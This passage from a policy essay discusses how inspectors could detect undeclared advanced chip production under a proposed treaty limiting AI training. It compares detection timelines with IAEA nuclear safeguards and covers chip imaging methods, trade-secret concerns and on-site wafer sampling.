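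N+2 was in roughly this position before the Mate 60 Pro went on sale. A programme that had bought every Chinese phone model until then would probably not have detected N+2.

### Would the result come in time?

Wasil and colleagues call a warning early if it comes before the cheating state has gained a meaningful advantage. Nuclear inspectors have tried to put numbers on this. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, for example 8 kg of plutonium. It also estimates the conversion time, meaning how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts:

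| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Their pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

The shorter the conversion time, the more often inspectors need to check the material. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the numbers for these goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, after several years of work.

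The Kirin 9000S was identified six days after it first went on sale, which is less than the shortest conversion time in the table. If the delay is counted from risk production instead, it was probably longer than any of those times.

The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues makes it possible to estimate a comparable deadline for chips. It bans AI training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. By its figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would take two years to do that many, so about 390 could do it in a month. Suppose the undeclared chips are a quarter as fast, each contains two large dies, and a quarter of them fail in packaging. The state would then need:

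390 × 4 × 2 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 4,160 working dies

That many chips would require 260 wafers at 16 good dies per wafer, Gregory Allen's 2025 figure for SMIC. A factory processing 5,000 wafers a month would start 260 in less than two days. At a yield of 1 percent, it would need about a month to start enough wafers.

The wafers would still need roughly 15 to 25 weeks for processing, packaging and testing, which is the only warning time. Inspectors who depend on finished chips cannot use it, because they have nothing to collect until it is over. Buying chips to analyse would therefore come too late to stop a first training run at this limit, but it could still help against a larger project. A run a hundred times bigger would take 26,000 wafers, or about five months of the factory's output, and an early phone made on the same process might go on sale before the last of those wafers were ready.

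The comparison with nuclear material fails in several ways. The IAEA starts from a measured stock at a known place and counts detection time from when some of the material goes missing. A chip process consists of machines, recipes and experienced engineers, so there is no stock to count. It also improves gradually, so there is no obvious day on which a state acquires it. Nor is there a chip equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium. The figure of 260 wafers is based on one proposed limit on training and would change in proportion to that limit.

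Late detection is also easier to remedy for chips than for plutonium. A bomb's worth of plutonium may be enough to change a military balance, whereas a chip factory adds to its owner's computing power month by month. If other states discovered the factory after a year, they could still cut off its spare parts or demand that it close. In a similar case, according to Baker's history of nuclear treaties, the United States took about five years to accuse Russia of developing a banned missile, but probably discovered the violation before the missile gave Russia a substantial strategic advantage.

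### Faster imaging would help only a little

Several research groups are trying to image whole chips faster. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set up its RAVEN programme to image every layer of an advanced chip within weeks. One promising method is X-ray tomography, which combines X-ray pictures from many angles into a three-dimensional model.

*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory version built at NIST, the US standards institute. The new detector collected 40 times as many X-ray photons as in the group's earlier work, 20 times faster. It scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours for the old detector. The team thought a scan of less than two hours would have produced a comparable image.

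This is still far from what a process test needs. The scan resolved details of 75 to 80 nm, but the finest wires in N+2 repeat every 40 nm and would blur together. The chip would not have survived either, because the team had thinned it to a few micrometres of wiring on a thin layer of silicon. At 10 hours per scan, imaging a similar thickness of wiring across a whole Kirin 9000S would take more than 300 years.

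Synchrotrons, large research facilities that produce very bright X-rays, do much better. Fonseca and colleagues cite a resolution of 4 nm, enough to measure any current process. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) mentions earlier synchrotron images of 16 nm chips at a resolution of 18.9 nm. This resolution is close to the width of N+2's finest wires and might be too coarse for N+3. The paper also describes using machine learning to reconstruct images from one sixteenth as many viewing angles, which cut the total time by a factor of up to 9.57. But few countries have synchrotrons, and a party might not trust one run by a rival.

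The months before a chip is available delay the process test far more than the analysis does, since an electron microscope can already determine the chip's process class in about a day. A scan that left the chip working would be more valuable than a faster one, because data-centre owners could get their chips back and inspectors could take larger samples. Whole-chip imaging would also help with the harder task of checking for required or forbidden circuits.

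### Trade secrets

Companies will probably object that the test would reveal their recipes to competitors. Such objections have influenced arms control before. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

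The objection is weak for chips already on sale. TechInsights sells reconstructions of SMIC's manufacturing steps, and SemiAnalysis has published N+3's dimensions. An official laboratory that measured four dimensions would reveal less than the companies' competitors can already buy.

The objection is stronger for processes that have not reached the market, where a reference sample could give a rival its first look. Several restrictions would reduce the risk:

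- The sample could be a test pattern of ordinary logic and memory cells, so that it contains no customer's design.
- It could stay sealed until a suspicious chip turns up.
- The agreement could limit the laboratories to specified cuts and ban chemical analysis unless there is a dispute over who made a chip.
- The laboratories could report only whether a chip is within the limit, and keep the measurements to themselves.

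The verification proposals include similar restrictions. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors only enough access to check for a violation, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests limiting data-centre inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks. Such restrictions have drawbacks. A ban on chemical analysis would make attribution harder, because materials can help to identify a factory. If the laboratory reported only "within the limit", other states would have no way to check its work.

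Chips from data centres raise a separate security problem. Some AI chips contain a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could make another device pass for that chip when inspectors check its location remotely. The agreement's register would therefore have to cancel the key of every chip sent to a laboratory.

States have accepted comparable intrusions before. Baker notes that nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker also thought states were less willing to accept costly verification for AI because they gave AI security a relatively low priority at the time.

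### What inspectors inside the plant would add

Sampling wafers on the production line would remove most of the delay. A factory forms the fins and gates before it adds the wiring, so an inspector could measure the fin and gate pitches, two of the most informative, weeks after a wafer entered the factory. A bought phone would provide the same information only after four to seven months. Chipmakers already check wafers during production with electron microscopes that image them from above and leave them usable. Inspectors could bring a reference sample to calibrate the factory's microscope and take away a few wafers to verify the results.

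Access to the production line also makes the sampling formula more useful, because a cheater can no longer hide undeclared chips by keeping them off the market. A factory that starts 5,000 wafers a month and takes 87 to 131 days to process them has about 14,500 to 21,800 on the line at once. If 260 of these belonged to an undeclared process and already had their gates, a random check of 150 wafers would have an 83 to 93 percent chance of finding at least one. The factory could try to hide those wafers during a visit, so inspectors would need to arrive unannounced and check the number of wafers against the factory's tracking system.

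Equipment logs would provide a further check because they record what each wafer went through, whereas a list of machines would not distinguish 14 nm from 7 nm-class production. Quadruple patterning appears in the logs as a recognisable sequence of repeated film deposits and etches. Mask purchases are also informative, because mask patterns are specific to one process. A company could falsify its logs, but they would have to agree with its mask orders, its materials use and the wafers that inspectors measure.

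It would be harder to watch a factory's exits for wafers than it was for missiles. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. One person can lift a standard wafer carrier, which holds 25 wafers, so the 260 wafers in the earlier example would fit into 11 carriers. Inspectors would also have to treat connected buildings as one site, given the overhead track that SemiAnalysis described between two SMIC factories.

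All these measures depend on knowing where the plants are. The IAEA reformed its inspections in the 1990s after the discovery of nuclear work at undeclared sites. Baker found that the IAEA had investigated secret nuclear facilities in four states, and that in three of them it had acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. An advanced chip plant would be difficult to build secretly because it needs scarce machines, a lot of electricity and hundreds of specialists. A small pilot line inside an ordinary chip factory would be easier to hide, and inspectors would probably need a tip from an employee or an intelligence agency to know where to collect wafers.
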